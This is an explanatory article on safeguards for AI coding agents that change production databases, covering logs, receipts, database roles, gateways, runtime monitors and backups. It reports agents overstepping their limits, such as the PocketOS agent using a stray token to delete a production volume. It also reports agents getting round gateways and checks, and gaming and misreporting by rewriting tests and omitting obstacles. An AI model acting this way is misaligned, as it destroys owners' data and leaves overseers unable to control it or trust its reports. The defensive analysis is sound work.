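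The tests were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, run in five harnesses, and none involved changes to a production database. The researchers also examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

### Comparing the pipeline's record with the database's

Zhao's remedy is a second record that the agent doesn't write, kept at a point every relevant action must pass through. For database changes, that point is the database itself. A ledger table or a complete log of committed changes will contain a deletion whether it came from the pipeline or over the live connection.

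For the rental firm, the comparison could work as follows:

1. In the same transaction as each change, the pipeline writes the number of the grant to a small table.
2. The database logs every change to the bookings table, with the account and the number of rows.
3. Every night, a job under an account that neither the agent nor the pipeline can use matches the two logs in both directions.

| Pipeline's record | Database's log | Likely explanation |
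|---|---|---|
| 1,840 deletions | 1,840 deletions | The change went through as approved |
| Nothing | 61,000 deletions | Somebody used another route, or the pipeline lost a record |
| 1,840 deletions | Nothing | The transaction never committed, or somebody altered a log |
| 1,840 deletions | 61,000 deletions | The pipeline's record is false |

The grant number in step 1 matters because matching by time alone would be guesswork on a busy day. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, a mail gateway shows four emails but the agent's signed log shows only three. The agent shares an account with some employees, so nobody can establish who sent the fourth, which is another reason to give the agent its own account.

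How independent the second record is depends on whom the firm suspects. The agent can't write to the database's log, so the log is good evidence of what the agent did. But an administrator may control both logs and could make them agree. If the firm suspects an administrator, it needs anchors or a record held by someone else. Dai and colleagues had the same problem because an operator could rewrite their outside log. They asked the model's provider for its stored copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched theirs exactly.

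A second record takes up extra storage. In that set of runs, the outside log had to hold at least 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, and the way the researchers stored it, it held 2.78 times as much.

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Some actions leave the firm altogether. The misled agent could invent rows in the firm's payments table, but not in the books of the payment company. Figuera proposes that services like this one issue signed receipts for what agents ask of them. His protocol, Sello, works like this:

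1. The agent's access token contains a public key that belongs to the agent's owner, here the rental firm. The token's signature prevents the agent from replacing that key.
2. The agent calls a service, such as the payment company.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it with its own, and publishes it in a public log built as a Merkle tree.
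5. The owner looks up all receipts for that token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

The agent holds none of the signing keys, so it can't forge a receipt. If the payments table contains three new payments but the payment company has issued no receipts for them, the firm has reason to investigate. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. A signed receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request.

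Figuera acknowledges that the protocol has limits. An agent that never calls a service leaves no receipts, so the owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. A service could collude with whoever runs the agent. The public log could also return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and because all ten would verify, the owner wouldn't know that any were missing. An owner can reduce that last risk by downloading the whole log or by having services publish to several logs.

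The largest obstacle is commercial, because a payment company gains little from issuing receipts. Figuera, who develops Sello, puts its adoption in 2026 at zero. Until that changes, the rental firm can get some of the same protection from documents that outside companies already send it, such as the nightly file from its bank.

The idea also helps less with the firm's own database, because a receipt signed by that database is independent of the agent but not of the firm's administrators.

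### Legal duties to keep and to erase

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. Zhao reports that, after a July 2026 amendment, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does, and one that tidies up car bookings probably isn't.

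Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't prescribe tamper-evidence or any other cryptography, and Zhao adds that it doesn't say which records would settle a given claim. A firm could presumably meet the wording with a log that its administrators can edit. The IETF's non-binding draft on agent identity is stricter and requires tamper-evident audit records.

But the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people have their personal data erased in some circumstances. If the firm deletes a customer's name from record 2 in the chain, every later check of the chain will fail.

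The usual solution is to encrypt personal details and store them outside the chain, which contains only a hash. The firm can then erase the details by destroying the key, and the chain remains valid. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway for agents' tool calls that instead clears the encrypted text but keeps the row, which also leaves the chain valid.

Deleting a key doesn't destroy it if software can compute it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each record's key from a batch key, and each batch key from one master secret. This is convenient for audits, because the firm can reveal the keys of three records without revealing the others. But anyone with the batch key can recompute a deleted record key. If the firm destroys the batch key, it also loses the other 99 records in the batch unless it has saved their keys separately, and anyone with the master secret could still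 derive the batch key again. For erasure, it is simpler to give each customer a separate random key. To erase a customer's data, the firm must then delete that key and any copies in its backups.

The hash that stays in the chain can also reveal the data it was computed from. If it covers only a phone number, anyone can hash every possible number until one matches. A long random value added to the text before hashing, and destroyed along with the key, prevents this.

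Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, on how long the firm keeps its records, and on whether the details left unencrypted, such as times and account names, still identify a person. Microsoft's ledger tables need particular care because the history table keeps a customer's old details after the firm has deleted her row, and the ledger feature blocks edits to that table. A firm should decide which columns contain personal data before turning the feature on.

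## Closing the other routes to the data

Every control described so far works only on changes that pass through it. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which reports the findings of a computer security panel for the US Air Force, addresses the same problem. The panel considered a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run his own programs, at a time when the usual defence was to keep outsiders away from the machine. An AI agent with a command line is in much the same position as that user, even when it is only trying to finish its task.

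The panel proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what that user may do. It set three conditions:

1. Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
2. Every access goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Security engineers call the second condition complete mediation. Anderson adds that any programs exempt from the checks become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two conditions themselves. GCOS III, an operating system of the time, did not meet this requirement. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without those limits, even when acting for a user. That made it part of the security mechanism, and with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to test completely.

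### The rental firm's pipeline as a reference monitor

The firm's pipeline falls short of complete mediation if an agent can reach the bookings in any other way. There are usually several.

| Route | What it avoids |
|---|---|
| SQL over a live connection | Review, trial runs and the pipeline's checks |
| The booking application's administration page | The same controls |
| The hosting provider's interface | The same controls, plus the database's constraints, triggers and log |
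| The pipeline's own configuration | Whichever step the agent removes |

The last route is a form of tampering, and coding agents can easily take it because the configuration usually sits in the same repository as the migrations. The firm can require separate approval for changes to the configuration and have the pipeline read it only from the main branch. It could also hire a tester to look for more routes, although Anderson warns that if the search finds nothing, the system's security is still unknown.

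A pipeline with a migration tool, a parser and an approval service is much too large to test completely. But the firm can apply the third condition to the program that holds the production password. If that program only compares a file with its signed approval, runs it and checks the row count, it might need only a few hundred lines of code. A fault in the parser could then send a bad change to the approver, but it couldn't cause an unapproved change to run.

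### The deleted volume at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its production database with a hosting provider called Railway. On 24 April 2026, a Friday according to the founder's account and a date that Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* confirms, a coding agent deleted it. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes these steps:

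1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It found an access token for Railway in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the identifier of a storage volume.
4. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, and the volume's backups disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

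None of this was SQL, so a policy check would have had nothing to parse, and no migration tool was involved. Constraints and triggers couldn't block the deletion either, because the request removed the storage the whole database ran on. If PocketOS had kept its change records on the same volume, it would have lost those too.

#### How much came back, and when

Accounts of the recovery differ mainly because they describe different days. Crane published his post on Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion. At that point Railway couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and he was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Techzine reports that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered, which fits the situation that Saturday.

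By Sunday, Crane had posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Leib's report for ABC News, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post saying the same thing, dated Monday 27 April. Time zones may explain the different dates. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back.

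Crane and Railway's chief executive both say the restoration took 30 minutes, and the chief executive told Leib he was counting from when he and Crane connected. PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days after the deletion. It most likely then got everything back, though the claim of a complete recovery is Railway's, and Crane's quoted statements confirm it only in general terms. PocketOS would still have had to combine the recovered database with any bookings that customers had entered in the old copy.

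Crane was not quite right at first about how the backups were lost. Railway's documentation does warn that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but Abdelwahab says the request made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. PocketOS couldn't use either set until Railway intervened.

#### The controls that were missing

A narrower token might have prevented the deletion. Crane says every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab replies that tokens can be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, and that this one covered the whole account. A token limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume. But a token for managing production's domains needs access to production, so limiting it by environment wouldn't have prevented the deletion. It would also have needed a limit on which operations it could perform,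 which Crane asks for.

A delay would have made the deletion reversible. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the interface the agent used deleted them at once. This was a failure of complete mediation because the rule covered only one of two routes to the same action. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same request while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes, according to *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's support forum. Railway has since added the delay to the interface.

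Finally, a recent backup in a separate account would have let PocketOS restore its own data on Friday afternoon.

### An agent's account of its own actions

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken the rules it had been given. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as the agent "on the record". Futurism cautions that his account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis and so isn't wholly reliable.

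A model writes such an explanation afterwards, based on the question and whatever transcript it still has. Investigators can check parts of it against the logs, such as the command and the token, but they can't confirm that the agent "guessed". An accusing question may well produce an apology whatever the cause. The only system rule the confession quotes forbids destructive Git commands, and deleting a storage volume isn't one.

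An agent can also be wrong about what it did. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, posted in May, Railway user danniel-porto (2026) reported that Railway's own agent had said it erased a production volume and created a new one. Railway's support bot replied that the user's screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", so neither had taken effect. The bot is automated too, and the state of the volume is better evidence than either message. After a loss, the rental firm should withdraw the agent's credentials and read the provider's logs before asking the agent anything.

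### Two other losses

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post for Prisma (Madden, 2026), mentions an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, that wiped a production database in July 2025. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, but the agent could still write to production. Withdrawing its write permission during the freeze would have made the database refuse the command. A separate development database would also have kept the damage away from live records.

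The second loss involved the "shadow database", a disposable database that older versions of Prisma used for planning migrations. At the start of every run, Prisma wiped it without asking, then replayed the whole migration history there to work out what the real schema should look like. If somebody pasted the production address into the shadow setting, planning a migration would erase production. In late July 2026, ten minutes into a session with an agent, a developer found every table empty in a production database hosted by Supabase.

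Madden cites this as an example of the shadow-database danger and notes that Supabase users have to configure the shadow database by hand. He doesn't describe the developer's settings, and his company was promoting a new version without a shadow database, so the cause is plausible but not established. If he is right, checking migration files would not have helped, because the data was lost before there was a new file to check. The missing control was a separate account for planning that could not delete anything in production.

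### Separate database roles

*Protection of Information*, a summary of classic security principles, defines least privilege as giving users and programs only the permissions they legitimately need. In PostgreSQL, an account and its permissions are called a role. The rental firm could create three:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON bookings TO agent_reader;

CREATE ROLE booking_app LOGIN;
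GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE ON bookings TO booking_app;

CREATE ROLE migrator LOGIN;
ALTER TABLE bookings OWNER TO migrator;
```

The agent can use the `agent_reader` account to count old cancellations. If it sends V214's DELETE from that account, PostgreSQL returns "permission denied" and removes nothing. The booking application can add and change bookings but can't delete them. Only the pipeline uses `migrator`, because that account owns the tables and can alter or drop them.

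A role with read-only access to tables can still change data through a stored function. A PostgreSQL function can be set to run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's, and by default every account may call a new function. If `tidy_bookings()` runs with the permissions of its owner, `migrator`, the agent can delete bookings by calling it in a SELECT. The firm has to withdraw the default permission to call such functions.

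The agent might also find the password for `booking_app` in a configuration file. The misled agent could then use it to mark the three unpaid bookings as settled, unless a constraint prevented this.

### Credentials that the agent never holds

The PocketOS agent could use its token because the token was on the same machine and hadn't expired. The rental firm could have the pipeline request a `migrator` login only after an approval, and have each login expire after 15 minutes. A copy left in a log would be useless an hour later. An agent that got hold of the login within those 15 minutes could still use it, so the pipeline has to run on a machine that the agent can't reach.

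Railway offers something similar for its own interface. A user signs in through the browser and chooses which projects an agent may manage. The agent's software receives short-lived tokens, none of which are stored on disk. An agent can still bypass these tools if it finds an old token. The agent at PocketOS sent its request with `curl`, a general program for calling web services, and an old token from a file, and it could do the same with Railway's new tools installed. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the protection in saying that a fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". A firm also has to find and revoke its old tokens.

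### Authorization on another machine

An agent that can edit the rules on its own machine can change what it is allowed to do. aiAuthZ, the gateway that Kodathala describes, keeps the rules, user keys and passwords on a separate host. It handles a request like this:

1. The employee's software signs each message to the agent with the employee's secret key. The signature covers the message, the time and a number that works only once.
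2. The gateway checks the signature and records who is using the session.
3. The agent sends the gateway a tool call with the identifier of the latest verified message.
4. The gateway looks up that employee's role and checks the tool, its arguments and the number of recent calls.
5. If the call is allowed, the gateway can insert the real password and forward the call. The agent has only a placeholder.

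A customer's remark that claims to come from the manager therefore gives the agent no extra permissions, because the signature still identifies the employee.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks designed to make them use dangerous tools. Among the 14 models that completed every scenario, refusal rates ranged from 38 to 100 per cent, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala says that a policy forbidding a tool will obviously block it, and that the useful result is that the outcome no longer depended on the model.

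The gateway doesn't stop an attack that needs only the employee's own permissions. If she is allowed to settle bookings, an agent misled by a customer's remark can settle them in her name unless a rule on the arguments prevents it. The gateway also doesn't stop someone who is allowed to delete data from deleting it by mistake.

The agent can also bypass the gateway. In tests with two agent harnesses, the models carried out sensitive actions through the harness's built-in shell, file and web tools without going through the gateway. Kodathala suggests three remedies, from weakest to strongest. A program can scan the harness's settings for tools that overlap with the gateway's. The firm can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Or it can keep every password on the gateway, so that calls by any other route cannot log in.

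### Tools without destructive commands

A firm can also remove dangerous commands from the tools an agent uses. Older versions of Prisma had a reset command that wiped the database, and error messages sometimes recommended it. Other tools print the name of the flag that overrides a warning. Madden blames this for a case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables in a project whose settings pointed at production.

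Prisma 8, the new version, has no reset command. If an agent runs the update command without a person present and the update would destroy data, the command stops and lists the operations responsible. The `-y` option accepts only the operations in that list. Each database also stores a marker for its schema version, and a migration written for a different starting version will not run. This would stop many runs against the wrong database, but not if production and staging were at the same version.

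Changes still need review, because an agent that deletes `status` from the schema description and adds `-y` will drop the column. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process with the production password from opening its own connection. Prisma plans a service that runs migrations remotely and takes a backup first, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs the password. They would still hold a token that can request a migration, so the service would have to limit which requests it accepts.

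### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, but the delay has to last until they are likely to look. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and the delay is 48 hours, the data disappears at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before an office that is closed at weekends would find out on Monday morning. The agent also must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the queue of deleted volumes.

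The delay may cover only some ways of losing data. Railway's 48-hour delay applies to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones, according to a reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a May thread started by a user who had accidentally replaced a production volume. The delay also doesn't apply to rows removed by a DELETE statement.

For those cases the firm needs backups in an account that the agent, the pipeline and the production server can't control. The production account can be allowed to add backups but not to delete or overwrite them. Snapshots in the production account can be lost along with the database, and Madden mentions an agent that deleted both a database on Amazon's cloud and its snapshots.

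A second copy with the same provider may not be enough. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund worth $124 billion, including those in a second region. The fund kept its data because it had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). Live replicas can't replace a backup because they copy deletions too.

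### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is the latest moment to which a firm can restore its data. Anything written after that moment is lost. The recovery time is how long the service takes to work again after a loss. Firms usually set a target for each and test whether they can meet it.

Suppose the rental firm takes ten bookings an hour, day and night, and an agent deletes its storage volume at 3 p.m. on a Friday. The recovery point depends on which copy survives outside the volume.

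| Latest surviving copy | Age at the deletion | New bookings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Log of changes, copied every five minutes | Up to 5 minutes | 0 or 1 |
| Daily backup from 2 a.m. | 13 hours | 130 |
| Weekly backup from Sunday, 2 a.m. | 5 days and 13 hours | 1,330 |
| Backup from three months ago | About 90 days | 21,600 |

The firm would also lose payments, cancellations and new return dates on older bookings. If it can accept losing at most an hour of bookings, it needs the log as well as a daily backup.

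Recovery might take two hours: 10 minutes to notice the loss, 30 to find an administrator and get access to the backups, 20 to copy the latest one, 20 to apply the log, 30 to check the result and 10 to reconnect the application. Staff would have to write down about 20 bookings by hand in that time. This estimate is a guess until the firm has rehearsed the restoration.

V214's faulty deletion needs a different calculation because it may go unnoticed for days. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If the firm used the same schedule and discovered the loss after ten days, every daily backup would lack the 59,160 bookings, but an older weekly backup would still have them. The firm should restore that backup to a separate server and copy the missing rows back, because replacing the whole production database would lose at least 2,400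 newer bookings.

### What these measures cost

Stricter permissions block some legitimate work. In a banking test, aiAuthZ allowed payments only to known payees and stopped all seven payments and account changes that attackers wanted. But it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the agents completed 80 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 100 per cent. Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway did more harm than good for the model that had already resisted every attack. The checks took at most 0.03 milliseconds in his main test, so the drawback is the wrong refusals and the work of dealing with them.

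*Protection of Information* warns that users bypass protection that is too inconvenient. An employee who has to wait a day for a routine query may save an administrator's password in a file, where an agent can find it. The firm should make safe work easy, for example by giving agents immediate read access to the tables they need, and reserve the slow procedure for changes that are hard to undo.

Each measure also adds something that staff must keep correct. A new table needs permissions for each role, and a new tool needs a rule in the gateway. If the gateway fails, the agents stop working, and an intruder who controls it can approve anything. A good starting point for a small firm is a read-only role, a search for old tokens and a backup in another account, since all three are cheap and need little upkeep.

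The firm also needs a direct way into the database when the pipeline is broken, for example if the approval service fails overnight while a stuck transaction is blocking new bookings. By Anderson's rule, that emergency route is part of the security mechanism and needs the same protection as the pipeline. The firm could keep the emergency password off every machine that agents use, require two people to release it, and send an alert whenever they do. Afterwards, an administrator would change the password, run a drift check and compare the database's log with what the two people say they did.

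## What the controls achieve when an agent adapts

Refusing a write removes the danger only if the agent then gives up or corrects its mistake. An agent may keep trying without being hostile, because developers train agents to finish tasks. It may treat a blocked deletion like a syntax error and rework the statement until it runs.

How often agents overstep their task varies a lot between models, even models from one company. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the next model in September 2026 because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal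 tests. OpenAI has since released two newer models. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, reports that both performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The rental firm may change models several times a year, so its controls should work whichever model it uses.

### Many attempts at an imperfect check

Suppose a check misses a harmful change with probability p, and the results of separate attempts are independent. It catches one attempt with probability 1 − p, and catches all of k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one miss is therefore

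1 − (1 − p)^k

With a miss rate of 2 per cent and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent.

| Miss rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 99% |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 18% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

For the total risk over 50 attempts to stay below 1 per cent, the check could miss only about one harmful change in 5,000. The firm would struggle to show that the check is that reliable. A check that misses 1 per cent of harmful changes has about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 300 in a test, so a perfect score can't rule out that miss rate. At that rate, the chance of at least one miss over 50 attempts is about 40 per cent.

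Real attempts are rarely independent. If each of 50 attempts, taken alone, has a 2 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can range from 2 to 100 per cent. It stays at 2 per cent if the agent keeps sending the same statement to a check that always returns the same result for it. It reaches 100 per cent if there are 50 ways to write the deletion, the check misses exactly one of them, and the agent tries them all.

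The risk is greater if the agent learns from refusals, because the miss rate then rises. If the agent learned enough from each refusal to double its chance of success, from 2 per cent to 4, 8, 16 and 32, it would have a 51 per cent chance of succeeding within five attempts, compared with 10 per cent for five independent attempts at 2 per cent.

Fixed rules are the best protection against an agent that simply keeps retrying. The trigger that blocks deletion of recent bookings rejects the fiftieth DELETE for the same reason as the first, and rewording the statement doesn't help. A fixed rule can still have gaps, such as a trigger that doesn't cover TRUNCATE, but a gap stays closed once the firm has found and fixed it.

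The firm should limit the number of attempts an agent gets at any check that can miss a dangerous change. With a 2 per cent miss rate, a limit of three attempts reduces the risk of such a change getting through from 64 to 6 per cent. Stopping at the first refusal would reduce it to 2 per cent, but would also end tasks over simple mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to let agents correct syntax errors freely and to pass a task to a person after the second refusal of a dangerous change. The person should receive every refused version, because someone who sees only a request to delete 4,900 rows would not know that the agent had first tried to delete 61,000.

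The pipeline also has to count refusals across tasks and sessions, because a limit of three attempts per task still allows 60 attempts over twenty tasks. At a 2 per cent miss rate, the chance of at least one miss in 60 attempts is about 70 per cent.

Ang and colleagues argue that an agent learns very little from a bare rejection, and that the system should explain the relevant policy, identify what caused the violation and suggest safe alternatives. This is good advice for a mistaken agent, but the same explanation shows an adaptive agent where the boundary lies. That hardly matters for an exact rule, because a two-year-old booking fails a three-year limit whether or not the agent knows the limit. It matters more for a row limit or a model judge, where the firm might give the agent a short reason and send the details to the reviewer.

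### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An agent can also follow the rules at every step and still produce a result the rules were meant to prevent. Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read total expenses but not an individual's expenses. It asks for a department's total travel costs, then for the same total without one employee. Both queries are allowed, but if the answers are $48,200 and $45,900, the agent can work out that the employee spent $2,300.

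Writes can combine in the same way. Suppose the rental firm allows an agent to correct return dates, and separately allows it to delete cancelled bookings older than three years. A faulty correction changes 2026 to 2016 on 800 cancelled bookings. The next deletion removes them, and the trigger allows it because the table now shows these bookings as ten years old. A careless agent could do this by accident, and an agent could also do it on purpose after the trigger had blocked it.

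The solution is a rule that covers the whole sequence of steps, such as "nobody may delete a booking within 30 days of a change to its return date". To apply it, the database or pipeline has to keep a record of earlier ones.

### What a runtime monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, a paper from 2000, works out which rules software can enforce by watching a program run. His monitor observes each step the program is about to take and halts the program before a forbidden one. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. Such a monitor can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule meets three conditions:

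1. The rule judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens afterwards can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. Informally, they state that some particular bad thing never happens.

Schneider's own example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. The rental firm's rule has the same form, with one small state machine for each booking:

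| State of the booking | Return date changes | Agent tries to delete it | 30 days pass without a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Becomes "recently changed" | Allowed | Stays "unchanged" |
| Recently changed | Stays "recently changed" | Refused | Becomes "unchanged" |

Basin (2012), summarizing Schneider's result, also counts access rules that depend on history as enforceable. These rules don't need much memory. The firm's rule needs one date per booking, and Schneider observes that the security rules of real systems seem to need only modest storage.

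Some other rules that the firm might want are out of reach.

| Rule | Can a halting monitor enforce it exactly? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pipeline's account deletes bookings | Yes | A single step breaks it |
| Nobody deletes a booking within 30 days of a date change | Yes | The steps so far decide the matter |
| Every customer who pays eventually gets a car | No | However long she has waited, a car could still come |
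| No customer waits more than ten seconds for a reply | No | The monitor can halt a program but can't stop time |
| Published totals reveal nothing about any one employee | No | The answer depends on other possible runs |

The last row is the two-totals problem. Whether a total reveals an employee's expenses depends on how it would have differed in another run, in which she spent a different amount. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent such leaks actually enforce a stricter rule. For example, the firm could publish one fixed table of department totals each month and refuse all other totals. That would prevent the subtraction but also block many harmless questions.

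His result also shows that several monitors working together enforce all their rules at once, so the firm can add a rule without weakening another. But each monitor must observe every step its rule mentions. If separate programs handle date corrections and deletions and share no memory, neither can apply the 30-day rule.

Schneider considers letting a monitor notify a program of a violation instead of halting it, so that the program can try another step. He finds that this option doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules. But his monitors recognise every violation. When a check can miss some, halting the program has the further advantage of preventing more attempts.

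A control that can hold writes back can enforce more rules than one that can only halt the agent. Suppose every refund needs a matching entry in the accounts, and an agent normally writes the refund first. A monitor that halted the agent at the refund would block legitimate work, but if it let the refund through, the matching entry might never be written. On a branch, neither write reaches production until the merge, so a check at the merge can examine the finished task and reject it if the entry is missing. This check doesn't cover a sequence spread over several branches unless the pipeline keeps its own history across merges.

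A complete version of this is unlikely to be on sale soon. Ang and colleagues describe rules over an agent's whole workflow as a direction for research. The system would have to follow information from SQL into a Python program, a file or a prompt and apply the same rule in each place. They suggest checking where information passes from one part to another, such as at tool calls, file writes, updates to the agent's memory and network requests. For now, the firm can write history rules for its few most valuable tables.

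### Changes that pass every rule and are wrong

V214 offers a good example of a change that passes every rule and is still wrong. Suppose the firm has moved the deletion to its own file and requires every booking to have a status code. The migration fails, because 412 bookings have the status "no-show" and the agent's mapping leaves that word out. The agent reads the error and adds one line to the mapping:

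```sql
    ELSE 3
```

Now every booking has a valid code, all the constraints hold and the migration runs, but code 3 means cancelled. If the firm charges full price for a no-show and only a small fee for a cancellation, its accounts are wrong for 412 bookings. Dropping the old column then deletes the only record of which bookings those are. The agent may have had no bad intention, since it got an error for a missing code and supplied one.

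Schneider points out that a formal rule expresses an informal requirement only if its terms cover everything that people meant by them. In his example, a ban on sending messages works only if "send" includes every way the system can send one, and some of those may be hard to find. He recommends deriving consequences from a rule or trying it on particular scenarios, and looking for results that conflict with the original purpose. The rental firm could list ten outcomes that it would never accept and check whether its rules reject them. The rules would allow a no-show to be changed to a cancellation, so the firm would learn that a rule was missing.

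Independent tests help for the same reason. Someone who has read the employee's request but not the agent's SQL might reasonably expect each code to have as many bookings as the word it replaces.

| Old status | Bookings before | New code | Bookings after |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirmed | 9,588 | 1 | 9,588 |
| completed | 126,000 | 2 | 126,000 |
| cancelled | 64,000 | 3 | 64,412 |
| no-show | 412 | None | 0 |

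The mismatch is obvious in this table, although both sides total 200,000. A second copy of the same model may be a poor choice for writing the test, because it could also treat a no-show as a kind of cancellation.

A test becomes less independent each time the agent sees its results. After enough failures, the agent may write a migration that passes the tests but doesn't do what was requested. The firm can withhold one test from the agent, run it only on the final version and show the result only to the reviewer. The reviewer could also see a few real bookings with each old status, before and after the change, which may be more useful than a page of explanation because reviewers have little attention to spare.

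Some requirements will always need a person to judge them. According to Zhao, an audit can't settle from an agent's records whether it followed rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information". The firm can record who decided that a no-show isn't a cancellation, but someone who knows the business has to make that decision.

### Rules and tests outside the agent's reach

So far the agent has had to satisfy rules and tests that other people wrote, but a coding agent can often edit those too. If the count of code 3 fails the test, the agent can change the expected number from 64,000 to 64,412, and the pipeline will report success.

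Schneider requires that a monitored program be unable to write to the monitor's rules or memory. By the same principle, an agent must be unable to write to anything else that a database change pipeline uses as evidence.

| Evidence | What the agent could gain by editing it | Where the firm can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rules | A row limit of 100,000 instead of 5,000 | A repository that only the data's owner can change |
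| Tests and expected results | A pass for a wrong migration | The same repository |
| The employee's request | "Three months" instead of "three years" | A ticket that the agent can comment on but not edit |
| Description of the tables | A note that code 3 includes no-shows | A catalogue that changes only after separate approval |
| Count of refusals and dates of changes | A fresh set of attempts, or an early deletion | A table that belongs to another account |

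The table description is easy to overlook because it doesn't block anything, but a reviewer or a model judge may consult it to decide whether the SQL is right. If the agent has added the note about no-shows, the wrong mapping will appear to match the documentation.

The agent always writes its own report, so the pipeline shouldn't rely on that report as evidence. According to thezvi, OpenAI's card also states that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, an agent could truthfully report that "all bookings now have a code" without telling the reviewer that 412 of them had none before.

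Agents sometimes have good reason to change a test. For example, replacing the `status` column with `status_code` breaks every test that reads `status`. The agent can propose the updated tests as a separate change, which a person approves before the migration runs. A proposal to change the rules should be judged under the existing rules, since otherwise it could include a rule that allows it. Requiring separate approval slows routine work, so the firm may decide to require it only for tests that protect production data.

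### Prevention, detection and recovery

Prevention controls stop a write before it takes effect, detection controls reveal it afterwards, and recovery controls repair the damage. Within each group, some controls weaken much more than others when an agent adapts.

| | Holds up well | Weakens as the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Permissions the agent doesn't have; constraints and triggers | Row limits, model judges, approval based on the agent's summary |
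| Detection | A log that the agent can't write to, compared with the list of approvals | Alarms for unusual activity |
| Recovery | Backups that the agent can't reach | Undo scripts that the agent wrote |

The controls in the middle column don't depend on judging whether a change looks harmful. An account without permission to delete bookings can't delete them, however persuasive the agent's reasons are. A backup preserves deleted rows whether the deletion was careless, clever or spread over thirteen statements. Separate backups are the best protection against data loss when an agent adapts, because they still work when every earlier control has failed. Withheld permissions are the next best, provided the agent has no other route to the data.

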